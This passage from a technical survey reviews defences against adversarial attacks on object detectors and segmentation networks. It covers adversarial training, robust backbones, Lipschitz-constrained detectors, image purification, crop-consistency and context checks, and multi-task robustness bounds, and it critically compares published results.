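Clean and attacked images should lead to different blends, so that neither kind is processed with a compromise between the two. Training pushes apart the discriminator's outputs for the two kinds of image, partly to make the discriminator harder to fool. A second version also learns to reconstruct the clean image from its internal features.

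The published results were far better than earlier ones. On Pascal VOC, RobustDet scored 75.4 on clean images, only 2.1 points below an ordinary SSD, and 41.5 under a 20-step PGD attack on the class loss with a budget of 8 levels. The second version scored 74.8 and 45.9. On COCO, RobustDet scored 36.7 on clean images and 20.6 under the class-loss attack, compared with 42.0 and 0.4 for an ordinary SSD.

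Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, repeated the test on the RobustDet model that Dong and colleagues released. They kept the budget of 8 levels and changed only the PGD step size, from 8 levels to 2. RobustDet's mAP under the class-loss attack fell from 41.5 to 0.7, below the 1.3 of an ordinary SSD.

Li and colleagues found that the discriminator worked only on large perturbations and failed against attacks that took several small steps. The step size in PGD helps to explain this. An attack that starts from the clean image and moves 8 levels per step within a budget of 8 can only leave a pixel value unchanged or shift it by 8 levels up or down, which is a very regular pattern for a network to recognise. With steps of 2 levels, the shift can also be 2, 4 or 6 levels, and the discriminator presumably treats the result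 as a clean image and selects filters that were never robust.

They ran the same test on the two earlier methods and on plain adversarial training with the total loss. The last column shows the score each method's own paper reported under its class-loss attack.

| SSD on Pascal VOC, budget of 8 levels | Clean | Class-loss attack | Box-loss attack | Class-loss attack, original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
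| Ordinary training | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | |
| Plain adversarial training | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | |
| Zhang and Wang | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 29.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 22.4 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 41.5 |

Adversarial training still helps under the stricter test, since detectors trained with any of the three versions keep about 20 points where an ordinary detector keeps 1. But the three versions score within 1.4 points of each other in every column. The gradients of the class and box losses conflict, but correcting for that made no clear difference here. Zhang and Wang's own comparison favoured their method by about 11 points. They used a one-step attack during training and trained the detector from scratch, while Li and colleagues started from a detector already trained on clean images.

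### Starting from a robust backbone

A detector's backbone usually starts as an image classifier trained on ImageNet, which contains more than a million labelled photographs. The earlier defences used backbones trained on clean ImageNet images and added attacked images only in the second stage, when training on a much smaller detection dataset. Li and colleagues argue that this is a mistake because adversarial training needs a great deal of data. They started instead from one of the freely available classifiers that had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet.

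The recipe also trains the whole detector on attacked images, but updates the backbone at a tenth of the usual learning rate to protect what it has already learned. To save time, it uses "free" adversarial training, which repeats each batch four times. Every pass yields gradients for both the weights and the image, so the weights and the perturbation can be updated together. This takes about as long as ordinary training and gives robustness comparable to that of full PGD training, which takes 20 times as long.

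On Pascal VOC with a budget of 8 levels, an ordinary Faster R-CNN has an mAP of 80.4 on clean images and 0.1 under the class-loss attack. With plain adversarial training, the scores were 58.5 and 19.0. The robust backbone and the new recipe raised them to 69.7 and 32.2. The defence still lowers the clean score by more than ten points, about half the drop from plain adversarial training.

The learning rate matters almost as much as the backbone. With the same optimiser but the full learning rate, the robust backbone scored 54.2 on clean images and 21.2 under attack, hardly better than an ordinary one. Freezing the backbone gave 64.5 on clean images and 30.0 under attack. Most of the robustness apparently comes from ImageNet pretraining, and detection training can erase it.

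The next table shows the same comparison on COCO for three designs, with a smaller budget of 4 levels. DN-DETR is a faster-training variant of DETR, and ConvNeXt-T is a newer convolutional backbone about the same size as ResNet-50. Each cell gives the score on clean images, then the score under the class-loss attack. A box counts as correct at an IoU of 0.5 or more, so these scores are higher than standard COCO scores.

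| Detector | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarial training, robust ResNet-50 | Adversarial training, robust ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2, 0.1 | 41.2, 18.6 | 49.3, 25.5 | 55.4, 32.4 |
| FCOS | 60.9, 1.4 | 35.6, 17.7 | 46.6, 25.2 | 53.8, 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9, 0.2 | 44.8, 18.4 | 49.1, 27.7 | 52.0, 32.0 |

With the same robust backbone, a two-stage detector, a one-stage detector and a detection transformer are within three points of each other under attack. Changing the backbone adds four to seven points to each. Perturbations computed on one hardened detector also did more damage to detectors that shared its backbone than to detectors that shared its design but not its backbone. Li and colleagues therefore moved computation from the detection layers into the backbone, which made all three detectors slightly more accurate, more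 robust and faster. Faster R-CNN, for example, rose to 56.5 on clean images and 33.3 under attack.

The hardened detectors mostly fail by missing objects or by reporting objects where there is only background. They do worst on small objects, where the hardened ResNet-50 detectors scored only 5 to 6 points under attack, averaged over COCO's stricter IoU thresholds.

All these scores are upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower them. Li and colleagues used 20 steps of PGD with the most damaging of four step sizes. They left out AutoAttack, the standard set of tests for classifiers, because it runs slowly on detectors and some of its attacks apply only to classification. In segmentation, increasing the number of attack steps from tens to hundreds changed some results completely.

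### Training on stored attack images

In 2026, Winter and colleagues tested a form of adversarial training that needs less computation. They used the attacks from their benchmark to perturb the Pascal VOC 2007 training images in advance, then trained COCO-pretrained detectors on the perturbed images, YOLOv3 for 50 epochs and Faster R-CNN for 20. Most of the attacks used the gradients of the detector being trained.

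The table shows YOLOv3's mAP after different kinds of training. OSFD is the feature-based attack that transferred best in the benchmark. EBAD and CAA are the two mislabelling attacks, and the numbers after their names are their budget settings.

| Extra training on | Clean | OSFD | EBAD 10 | EBAD 50 | CAA 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.6 | 22.0 | 18.1 | 12.3 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 8.3 | 48.7 | 28.1 | 28.0 |
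| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 73.6 | 53.5 | 73.9 |
| EBAD 50 | 68.7 | 49.4 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 69.4 |
| CAA 30 | 72.2 | 53.0 | 72.1 | 60.6 | 72.2 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD 50 | 73.0 | 68.9 | 73.5 | 64.8 | 73.7 |

Training on OSFD raised the mAP under that attack from 6.6 to 69.1 and lowered it by 2.3 points on clean images. The detector remained weak against EBAD at a budget of 50, which visibly distorts the image. Replacing a quarter of the OSFD images with EBAD images raised the score against EBAD from 53.5 to 64.8 and lowered the score against OSFD by only 0.2. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the attacks' different aims, since EBAD changes labels and OSFD also disrupts boxes. The same mix raised Faster R-CNN's score against EBAD at the same budget from 51.5 to 62.1 and lowered its score against OSFD by 1.6 points.

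They also mixed clean images into the attacked training set and concluded that a fully attacked set is best. The results clearly support this for CAA, where cutting the share of attacked images to 25% lowered the score under OSFD from 53.0 to 23.0. The support is weaker for OSFD, where training with only 25% attacked images still gave 64.1 under OSFD and 74.1 on clean images.

These scores are far higher than those of Li and colleagues, whose best detector on Pascal VOC kept 32.2 of its 69.7 points under direct attack. The likely reason is that Winter and colleagues did not recompute the test attacks against the hardened models. They write that they used the same set of attacks as in the benchmark, and they describe no new computation. The YOLOv3 trained on OSFD also scored slightly higher on images attacked by CAA (73.9) than on clean ones (73.5), which would be unlikely if the attack had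 used the hardened model's own gradients.

The row for clean images is further evidence, since ordinary training without any attacked images more than doubled the mAP under EBAD 10, from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues suggest that the extra training helped by adapting the detector from COCO to Pascal VOC, but its clean mAP on Pascal VOC did not change. A simpler explanation is that the extra training changed the weights, so a perturbation computed for the old weights worked less well on the new ones.

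If the adversarial images were not regenerated for the hardened detector, the table measures only how well the attack transfers to it from the original. A model can resist transferred perturbations and still lose much of its accuracy to a direct attack, as the hardened classifier of Mądry and colleagues did. The 69.1 for YOLOv3 is therefore good evidence of robustness against an attacker who has downloaded the public model and doesn't know that its owner has trained it further, but little evidence of robustness against one who obtains the hardened weights and runs OSFD again.

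Storing the images in advance also fixes the perturbations, whereas in the min-max problem they are recomputed as the model changes. The model can therefore learn to cope with that one collection, much as RobustDet learned to recognise coarse perturbations.

### Robust training for segmentation

Segmentation defences went through the same sequence of early success, stricter tests and renewed focus on the backbone. Xu, Zhao and Jia introduced dynamic divide-and-conquer adversarial training (DDC-AT) in 2021. It adds output branches to the network during training and sends pixels to different branches according to how they react to the perturbation. The branches are removed after training, so the finished network is no larger than before.

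The PSPNet released with DDC-AT appeared less robust as attacks ran longer, and the 300-step attacks built for SEA reduced its mIoU to zero at a budget of 8 levels. Adversarial training did help at a budget of half a level, where this network kept more correct labels than an ordinary PSPNet.

Gu and colleagues concluded that the attack used in training was too weak, so they trained networks on images attacked with SegPGD, which puts less weight on pixels that are already misclassified. These networks were more robust than those trained with plain PGD. But their tests stopped at 100 attack steps, and Croce and colleagues concluded from tests with SEA that earlier adversarial training for segmentation had produced models with little or no robustness.

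Like Li and colleagues in their work on detection, Croce and colleagues later trained segmentation models starting from backbones already adversarially trained on ImageNet. This cut training time by a factor of up to six and produced the first segmentation models that withstood SEA. Their UPerNet still labels about 73% of Pascal VOC pixels correctly at a budget of 8 levels, where ordinary networks fail almost completely, but SEA reduces this to 28% at 12 levels.

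Robust backbones also help in panoptic segmentation, which gives every pixel a class and separates individual objects. Results are scored by panoptic quality, which measures out of 100 how well a model finds the right regions and outlines them. Li and colleagues retested an earlier defence paper's ordinary baseline model on COCO, at a budget of 4 levels. It had scored 12.3 under that paper's attack, but scored 1.5 under the class-loss attack with small steps. The earlier paper's defended model scored 15.9 under the weaker attack, while a model trained from a robust backbone scored 20.6 under the stronger one.

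### Limiting how far the output can move

Adversarial training protects best against attacks that resemble those used in training. In July 2026, Lébé and colleagues tested LipSSD, an SSD detector that is trained without attacks and whose layers cannot amplify a change in their input.

A function g is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂

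Suppose the Lipschitz constant L is 1 and the perturbation has an l2 norm of at most 3. The vector of all logits can then change by at most 3 in l2 norm, so the gap between any two logits can shrink by at most 3√2, or about 4.2. A box whose correct class leads every other class by 5 therefore keeps its label under any such perturbation.

The exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is impractical to compute, but it is at most the product of the layers' constants. For ten layers, this bound is 1,024 if each layer can double a change in its input, and 1 if each layer has a constant of 1. Lébé and colleagues therefore constrain each layer separately.

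The constant of a linear or convolutional layer is its largest singular value, which is the most that it can stretch any input. Dividing the weights by that value brings the constant down to 1, but it also shrinks the smaller singular values, and a signal that passes through many such layers fades. LipSSD avoids this by pushing all the singular values towards 1. For most layers it reshapes the filters into a matrix M, divides M by its largest singular value, and then repeats

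M ← 1.5 · M − 0.5 · M Mᵀ M

Each round replaces every singular value s with 1.5s − 0.5s³. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98, while a value of 1 stays at 1. The calculation runs in every training pass, so the constraint holds throughout training.

LipSSD also replaces ReLU, the usual activation function, with one that sorts values within small groups, because ReLU loses part of the signal by setting negative values to zero. It replaces most of the pooling layers, which shrink the feature maps, but keeps one with overlapping windows. That layer has a Lipschitz constant of 3, which triples the bound for everything after it. The layers that adjust the boxes are unconstrained, because it is unclear how well constrained networks can predict coordinates. An attacker can therefore still move the boxes, and Lébé and colleagues offer measurements for LipSSD but no guarantee.

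The training loss gives some control over the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Lébé and colleagues multiply the logits by a number τ inside the cross-entropy. With two classes and a logit lead of 1 for the correct one, τ = 1 gives that class a probability of 0.73, so training keeps pushing for a larger lead. With τ = 10 the probability is above 0.9999, and training has almost nothing left to correct. Small values of τ produce larger leads, which are harder to overturn, but they also reduce accuracy somewhat on difficult images.

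Lébé and colleagues attacked their detectors on Pascal VOC with 40 steps of PGD, 100 of DAG and 50 of TOG. They tested SLipSSD, a variant that rescales each layer's output, which loosens the bound and makes training easier. They also compared against Zhang and Wang's adversarial training. The perturbation budgets are l2 norms, and the larger, 5, allows an average change of about 2.5 levels per colour value.

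| Detector | Budget | Clean | PGD, class loss | PGD, box loss | DAG | TOG, fabrication | TOG, vanishing | TOG, mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 3 | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| SLipSSD | 3 | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 7.0 | 24.1 | 19.5 | 40.0 |
| LipSSD | 3 | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 25.7 | 41.4 | 37.4 | 52.0 |
| SSD, adversarial training | 5 | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 32.6 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
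| SLipSSD | 5 | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.7 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 13.6 |
| SLipSSD, adversarial training | 5 | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 36.2 | 34.7 | 53.7 |

LipSSD, which is trained without attacked images, retains between 16.6 and 52.0 points of mAP under attack, where an ordinary SSD retains almost none. It loses 22 points of clean mAP, about as much as early adversarial training did. SLipSSD loses less clean accuracy but is also less robust, and it nearly fails at the larger perturbation budget.

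The headline gain of up to 15 points between the two adversarially trained models comes from a single attack, TOG's mislabelling form, where SLipSSD scored 53.7 and SSD 38.4. On the other three attacks not used in training, SLipSSD led by 1.6 to 5.2 points, and on the two used in training it did slightly worse. An attacker can choose the most effective attack, so each model's lowest score matters most. With adversarial training, that score is 13.2 for SLipSSD, under PGD on the class loss, and 15.1 for SSD, under DAG. By that measure, the Lipschitz constraint did not improve on adversarial training alone on Pascal VOC.

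In the same experiment, Lébé and colleagues also trained SSD by Zhang and Wang's original procedure, and it reached only 46.6 on clean images and 7.5 under the class-loss attack. Removing batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using statistics from the batch, and changing the optimiser raised these scores to 64.1 and 16.8. Part of the large loss of accuracy in early adversarial training therefore came from ordinary training choices.

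The constraint works better on narrower tasks. KITTI, a driving dataset, has three classes in these tests, and in LARD the only objects to detect are runways in simulated views from an aircraft. With a budget of 1, LipSSD's mAP on KITTI was 76.8 on clean images and 65.3 under the class-loss attack, compared with 79.8 and 22.9 for SSD. On LARD, LipSSD and SSD scored almost the same on clean images, at 94.8 and 95.1, but 22.4 and 2.6 under attack. These images are 1,024 pixels wide and high, so a budget of 1 allows an average change of about 0.14 levels per colour value. On KITTI with a budget of 3, LipSSD's mAP under the box-loss attack was 48.9, compared with 7.0 for SSD.

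The method also works on FCOS, although the trade-off between clean performance and robustness looked different. On LARD, constraining FCOS lowered its score on clean images from 96.5 to 88.8 and raised its score under the class-loss attack from 16.0 to 67.1.

Training a LipSSD takes about twice as long as training an SSD, but the finished network runs at normal speed because its weights fit into ordinary convolutional layers. The larger drawback is that a constrained network cannot start from existing ImageNet weights, which don't satisfy the constraint, so it cannot use the robust backbones that helped Li and colleagues and Croce and colleagues most. Lébé and colleagues suggest training constrained backbones on ImageNet first. They left out detection transformers because limiting the Lipschitz constant of attention layers is still an open problem.

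## Cleaning the image or checking it for inconsistencies

Resizing an attacked image undid most of the damage from AFOG on DETR and from DAG on Faster R-CNN, although the resizing wasn't intended as a defence. This suggests that a defender could process each image before the model receives it, disrupting the perturbation while preserving the picture, without retraining the model. A defender can also leave the image unchanged and check the model's output for signs of an attack. Both approaches can look strong against an attacker who doesn't know about them, so the most important tests use an attacker who does.

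### JPEG compression and random changes

JPEG splits an image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from flat to finely striped. It divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are usually largest for the finest patterns, which people see least well. Attackers want changes that people can't see, so compression has a chance of removing them, as *A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers* (2022) explains.

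Suppose a fine pattern in an image has a strength of 3 and JPEG's step size for that pattern is 20. JPEG divides the strength by the step size and rounds the result, so it stores 3/20 = 0.15 as 0. A perturbation that raises the strength to 9 gives 0.45, which also rounds to 0, so compression removes it. A perturbation that raises the strength to 11 gives 0.55, which rounds to 1 and decodes to a strength of 20. The perturbation changed the strength by 8, but after compression the clean and perturbed images differ by 20. An attacker who knows the step sizes can choose a perturbation that raises the strength just past the rounding point.

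Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested JPEG and several other transformations on ImageNet classifiers. Their best defence stopped 60% of strong attacks by someone with partial knowledge of the system and 90% of strong black-box attacks. They credited this partly to randomness and partly to operations, such as rounding, that have no useful gradient for an attacker to follow. According to *Keep It Real* (2025), Shin and Song then bypassed JPEG entirely by making it differentiable. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* reports that, even without such an attacker, strong compression lowers accuracy on clean images and weak compression often leaves the perturbation in place.

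The same trade-off appears on detectors. *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization* (2018) attacked a Faster R-CNN face detector until it found only 0.5% of faces. JPEG compression at quality 75, a typical setting, raised this to 5%, and only very low quality restored detection of most faces. In *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024), JPEG at such a low quality (20) reduced mAP on clean images from 46 to 41 and speed from 63 frames per second to 8. It raised mAP under attack only from 22 to 23, but the attack was a visible patch, which compression is poorly suited to removing.

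Random changes to the image do no better. In tests on classifiers, *Rapid Plug-in Defenders* (2023) found no level of random noise that gave good accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Random resizing and padding kept clean accuracy high but recovered little under attack. An informed attacker can also average the gradient over many random draws, much as Lee and Kolter did to make their patch work in many positions. *NumbOD* (2024) tried changing the brightness of attacked images and adding spatter to them, but the mAP of a Faster R-CNN stayed below 25 on average.

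### Learned purification

An autoencoder can learn to clean images. Its encoder turns an image into an internal representation, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that representation. *Preprocessing-based Adversarial Defense for Object Detection via Feature Filtration* (2024) places an autoencoder in front of a detector. During training, a second network, the critic, pushes the representations of clean and attacked images to be alike, so that the decoder works from features the perturbation has not changed. According to the survey *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025), the defence still lowers mAP on clean images, and strong attacks adapted to preprocessing can get around it.

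A much simpler autoencoder recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested it with YOLOv5 on 999 COCO images of vehicles. The attack lowered mAP from 28.9 to 16.4, and cleaning raised it to 17.0, recovering about a twentieth of the loss. At a strict IoU threshold of 0.75, cleaning lowered the score from 16.8 to 16.0, because the rebuilt images lost fine detail that the detector needs to place boxes. The design may explain part of the failure. The autoencoder trained only on clean images, and its internal representation holds 1.28 million values for an image of 480,000 values, so nothing forces it to discard noise. The attack was also mild, a procedural noise pattern made without gradients.

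Diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, are stronger cleaners. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which first mixes the attacked image x′ with random noise z:

x_noisy = √a · x′ + √(1 − a) · z

If a is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, while a perturbation of 8 levels is about 0.06, so the noise swamps it. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step and produces a natural-looking image. More noise erases more of the attack but also more of the picture. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce this trade-off in *ADBM* by training the model to return to the clean original. DiffPure did much better than earlier defences on classifiers, including against attackers who computed gradients through it, but it is too slow for real-time use, which rules it out for most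 video detectors.

*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection through Conditional Diffusion Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to detectors. The method covers the image with random mosaic blocks, then restores it with a diffusion model guided by the original image. The table compares its results against PGD attacks with those from the other detector tests.

| Cleaning method and test | Clean mAP, before and after cleaning | Attacked mAP, before and after cleaning |
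|---|---|---|
| JPEG, Pascal VOC (Ye and colleagues) | 82.4, 80.4 | 31.0, 43.7 |
| JPEG, COCO (Ye and colleagues) | 67.8, 64.0 | 33.6, 48.8 |
| JPEG at quality 20, patch attack | 46, 41 | 22, 23 |
| Autoencoder, COCO vehicles | 28.9, not reported | 16.4, 17.0 |
| Diffusion restoration, Pascal VOC | 82.4, 82.4 | 31.0, 80.8 |
| Diffusion restoration, COCO | 67.8, 67.8 | 33.6, 61.1 |

The diffusion results look almost too good, probably because the attack was weak. It left the undefended detector with an mAP above 30, where white-box attacks often leave less than 5. In the same experiment on Pascal VOC, adversarial training scored 75.0 under attack and lost no accuracy on clean images. The best detector of Li, Chen and Hu scored less than half that under direct attack and also lost accuracy on clean images. Ye and colleagues also report their main gain over an earlier defence for attackers who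 do not adapt to the defence.

### Segmenting overlapping crops

An attack on every label has a weakness that an attack on one label lacks, because it produces thousands of wrong labels and a loss such as DAG's does not require them to agree with each other. A segmentation network labels each pixel partly from its surroundings, so the perturbation at distant pixels may help keep a label wrong. If the defender removes some of the surroundings, the wrong label may change, while a correct one usually stays the same.

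Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, turned this into a test. The defender cuts a random square of 512 by 512 pixels from the image, then a second one shifted by 32 to 64 pixels in each direction. The network segments each crop separately, so every pixel in the overlap, which covers 77% to 88% of each crop, gets two labels. The defender uses mIoU to measure how well the two sets of labels agree.

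For example, two crops might overlap in ten pixels. In a clean image, the model might label six of these pixels road and four car in the first crop, and change only one car pixel to road in the second. The IoU is 6/7 for road and 3/4 for car, a mean of about 0.80. In an attacked image, the model might label five pixels road and five car in each crop, with the labels matching on only two road pixels and two car pixels. Both IoUs are 2/8, or 0.25. The defender averages the mean IoU over K pairs of crops and flags the image if the average falls below a threshold chosen from clean images.

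The check needs no training or examples of attacks. Five pairs of crops contain about 1.25 times as many pixels as one Cityscapes image, so checking them roughly doubles the computation. Using 50 pairs multiplies it by more than 13.

Xiao and colleagues attacked two segmentation networks, DRN and DLA, with DAG and Houdini on 500 images each from Cityscapes and BDD100K, a set of driving videos. The attacks made the networks output chosen label maps, such as a drawing of Hello Kitty, a single class for the whole image, or a real street scene without cars. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, and is 50% for guessing.

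For comparison, they also tested a simpler check that blurs the image and measures how much the labels change. Each cell in the table gives the AUC for DRN on BDD100K, first against an attacker who ignores the check, then against one who knows about it.

| Check | DAG, car-free scene | DAG, Hello Kitty | Houdini, car-free scene | Houdini, Hello Kitty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 100%, 31% | 100%, 89% | 100%, 1% | 100%, 48% |
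| Crops, 1 pair | 98%, 89% | 100%, 99% | 99%, 89% | 99%, 99% |
| Crops, 5 pairs | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Crops, 50 pairs | 100%, 99% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 99% | 100%, 100% |

The informed attacker beat the blur check by building the blur into the network as an extra layer and computing gradients through it. An AUC of 1% means that nearly every attacked image changed less under blur than the clean images did. To attack the crop check, the attacker drew K random crops at every step and pushed the predictions for the whole image and all the crops towards the chosen label map together. This attack ran for about 300 steps, three times the usual number, and could change pixel values by up to about 15 levels on average. The crop check still worked almost perfectly, and its lowest AUC with 50 pairs was 93%, for Houdini on the DLA network.

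Xiao and colleagues suggest that the attacker fails because there are too many possible crops, with about 660,000 positions for the first crop alone in a Cityscapes image. But neighbouring crops contain nearly the same picture, so an attacker need not defeat each one separately, and universal perturbations show that one pattern can work on thousands of different images. The attack may have stopped too early, as early tests of other segmentation defences did. The informed attacker also had to produce one particular label map, which is harder than producing any wrong labels that agree across crops. The results are strong evidence that the defence works against the attacks of 2018, but they don't show whether a modern attack with more steps and a free choice of wrong labels would succeed.

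### Context checks on detectors

A detector's labels can also be inconsistent with the scene. DAG picks its wrong labels at random, so it may make the detector label a dog on a kitchen floor as a train. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) presents SCEME, a system that looks for such mismatches in Faster R-CNN. In the paper's example, the detector labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign, although there is a zebra crossing beside it.

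SCEME links every proposal to every other proposal and to the scene as a whole. A small network updates each proposal's features with information from the others, and attention determines how much each one contributes. It can draw on four kinds of context:

- other proposals on the same object, which should have the same label
- other objects, with their usual positions and sizes
- the background around the object
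- the whole scene

SCEME combines the proposal's features with the values that controlled the update to form a context profile. It has one autoencoder per class, trained on the profiles of clean objects. An autoencoder trained only on speed limit signs reconstructs the profile of a stop sign poorly. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, SCEME flags the region.

The table gives the AUC on COCO for perturbations confined to one object or one patch of background. Feature squeezing, an older check, reduces the number of colours and smooths the image, then checks whether the prediction changes.

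| Check | Wrong label | Hidden object | Invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 68.1% | 68.2% | 57.8% |
| Co-occurrence statistics | 60.5% | not applicable | not applicable |
| SCEME, region features only | 90.1% | 97.6% | 81.0% |
| SCEME | 95.9% | 98.4% | 88.6% |

Used alone, statistics on which objects appear together do little better than guessing. Most of SCEME's success comes from the region's own features, which include some information about the surroundings, and the explicit links add one to eight points. The check generally works better in scenes with many objects, where there is more context to compare.

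In a separate test on 1,000 perturbed stop signs, SCEME detected 54% when allowed to wrongly flag 0.1% of clean regions, and 74% when allowed to wrongly flag 1%. Feature squeezing detected none at either rate. Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% may be too high in practice. If it held for all 300 proposals that Faster R-CNN classifies in an image, roughly every third or fourth image would have a false alarm.

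These results provide little evidence about how the defense would perform against attacks on every label. Li and colleagues perturbed one object at a time, so the rest of the scene stayed intact and could be used to detect the attack. An attack such as DAG changes the features of all the proposals at once. The tests also assumed an attacker who knew the detector but did not try to fool the autoencoders.

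### Coherent false scenes and empty outputs

An attacker can choose wrong labels that fit together. The static pattern of Metzen and colleagues makes the model output a complete, plausible street scene, which a check for unlikely combinations of objects would not flag. TOG's vanishing attack leaves few or no objects to compare. SCEME's background autoencoder detected single hidden objects well, but if every object were missing, it would have to work without any correctly labelled neighbours. Winter and colleagues also list later attacks designed with context checks in mind.

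The crop check is less exposed to this objection because it measures whether a label stays the same when its surroundings change, not whether the labels make sense. Xiao and colleagues' car-free street is a coherent false scene, and their single-class map resembles an attack that erases everything. The check caught both almost every time with five or more pairs of crops. The car-free street was harder to catch with one pair, where the AUC against the informed attacker was 89%, compared with 99% for Hello Kitty. The check would miss a perturbation that produced the same false labels in every crop, because the overlaps would agree.

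None of these studies tested a model released in 2025 or 2026. They tested the crop check on DRN and DLA, SCEME on Faster R-CNN, and the December 2025 autoencoder on YOLOv5, released in 2020. Winter and colleagues review cleaning and checking in their 2026 benchmark, but the only defence they test is adversarial training. *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* proposes combining the crop check with adversarial training against attacks that flood NMS, but does not test the combination.

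## Guarantees on how many labels one perturbation can change

Researchers tested the defences described so far against particular attacks, and stronger attacks later broke several of these defences. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within a stated budget can change an output, whatever method the attacker uses. For a model with many outputs, the useful certificate gives the number of labels guaranteed to stay unchanged. That number depends partly on whether having many outputs makes a model harder or easier to fool, and published answers to that question conflict.

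### Do many outputs protect a model?

*Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) treats each output as a separate task, so a segmentation network has one task per pixel. It measures vulnerability as the largest change in the average loss that a small perturbation can cause. For a tiny perturbation, this is roughly the perturbation's size times the norm of the gradient of the average loss with respect to the image.

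With M tasks, that gradient is the mean of M separate gradients g₁ to g_M. If they point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel. Mao and colleagues derive

vulnerability ∝ √( ( 1 + (2/M) · Σ over pairs i > j of Cov(gᵢ, gⱼ) / Cov(gᵢ, gᵢ) ) / M )

The covariance, Cov, is large when two gradients tend to point the same way. If all the covariances between different tasks are zero, the formula reduces to 1/√M, so 100 unrelated outputs are a tenth as vulnerable as one. Mao and colleagues conclude that with infinitely many unrelated tasks, no perturbation could fool them all.

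Because pixels in an image are related, adding outputs reduces vulnerability only up to a point. If every pair of the M tasks has the same ratio c in the formula, the vulnerability relative to a single output is √((1 + (M − 1)c)/M), which approaches √c as M grows. With c = 0.25, it stays above half that of a single output, however many pixels the image has.

Mao and colleagues tested the prediction on a Cityscapes segmentation network by attacking random subsets of its output pixels. As the subsets grew, the gradient shrank and accuracy under attack rose, fastest when the pixels were few and far apart. They also trained networks on several tasks at once. Adding depth estimation and image reconstruction to segmentation raised the mIoU under a joint attack from 15.75 to 16.36. On Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes with labels for many tasks, an extra task made the main one more robust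 in 90 of 110 pairings.

The formula describes the average loss, which is a poor measure of how many labels are wrong. Part of the drop comes from dividing by M, since the gradient of the summed loss grows as √M under the same assumptions. A PGD sign step also ignores the gradient's size. Mao and colleagues assume that each task's gradient averages zero because the model has finished training, but training drives the gradient with respect to the weights towards zero, not the gradient with respect to the image. They say their result explains the inherent robustness of segmentation, yet ordinary segmentation networks fail almost completely under attacks that weight pixels better.

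*Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) tested the claim on 935 models trained on combinations of Taskonomy tasks. Its results agreed with those of Mao and colleagues under l2 budgets. Under l-infinity budgets, extra tasks did not reliably help, particularly above 4 levels. At 8 levels, the segmentation error rose by 82% in a network that did only segmentation, and by 86% to 97% in networks with a second task. With larger backbones, 80% of the multi-task models were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts when the attack targeted one task.

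Ghamizi and colleagues explain this with a bound of their own. Adding one task to a set of equally weighted tasks raises the vulnerability by at most

ε · ( average ‖g_new‖ + largest average ‖gᵢ‖ among the existing tasks )

The bound does not include the number of tasks, so the paper argues that the weakness of the new task and of the weakest existing task matters more. The bound is only an upper limit and does not rule out a fall in vulnerability, so the argument depends on the experiments. Giving dominant tasks less weight in training seemed to help, reducing the rise in segmentation error under PGD to 52–58%. A stronger version of PGD that adjusts its own step size brought the rise back up to 88–93%.

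### Counting the labels an attacker can flip

A multi-label classifier predicts whether each class is present, so it can label one photograph both "dog" and "sofa". *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers* (Yang, Han and Zhang, 2020) defines a classifier's attackability on an image as the largest number of labels that a single perturbation within an l2 budget can flip. Finding that number exactly is NP-hard because the search is over subsets of labels, and 20 labels have about a million subsets.

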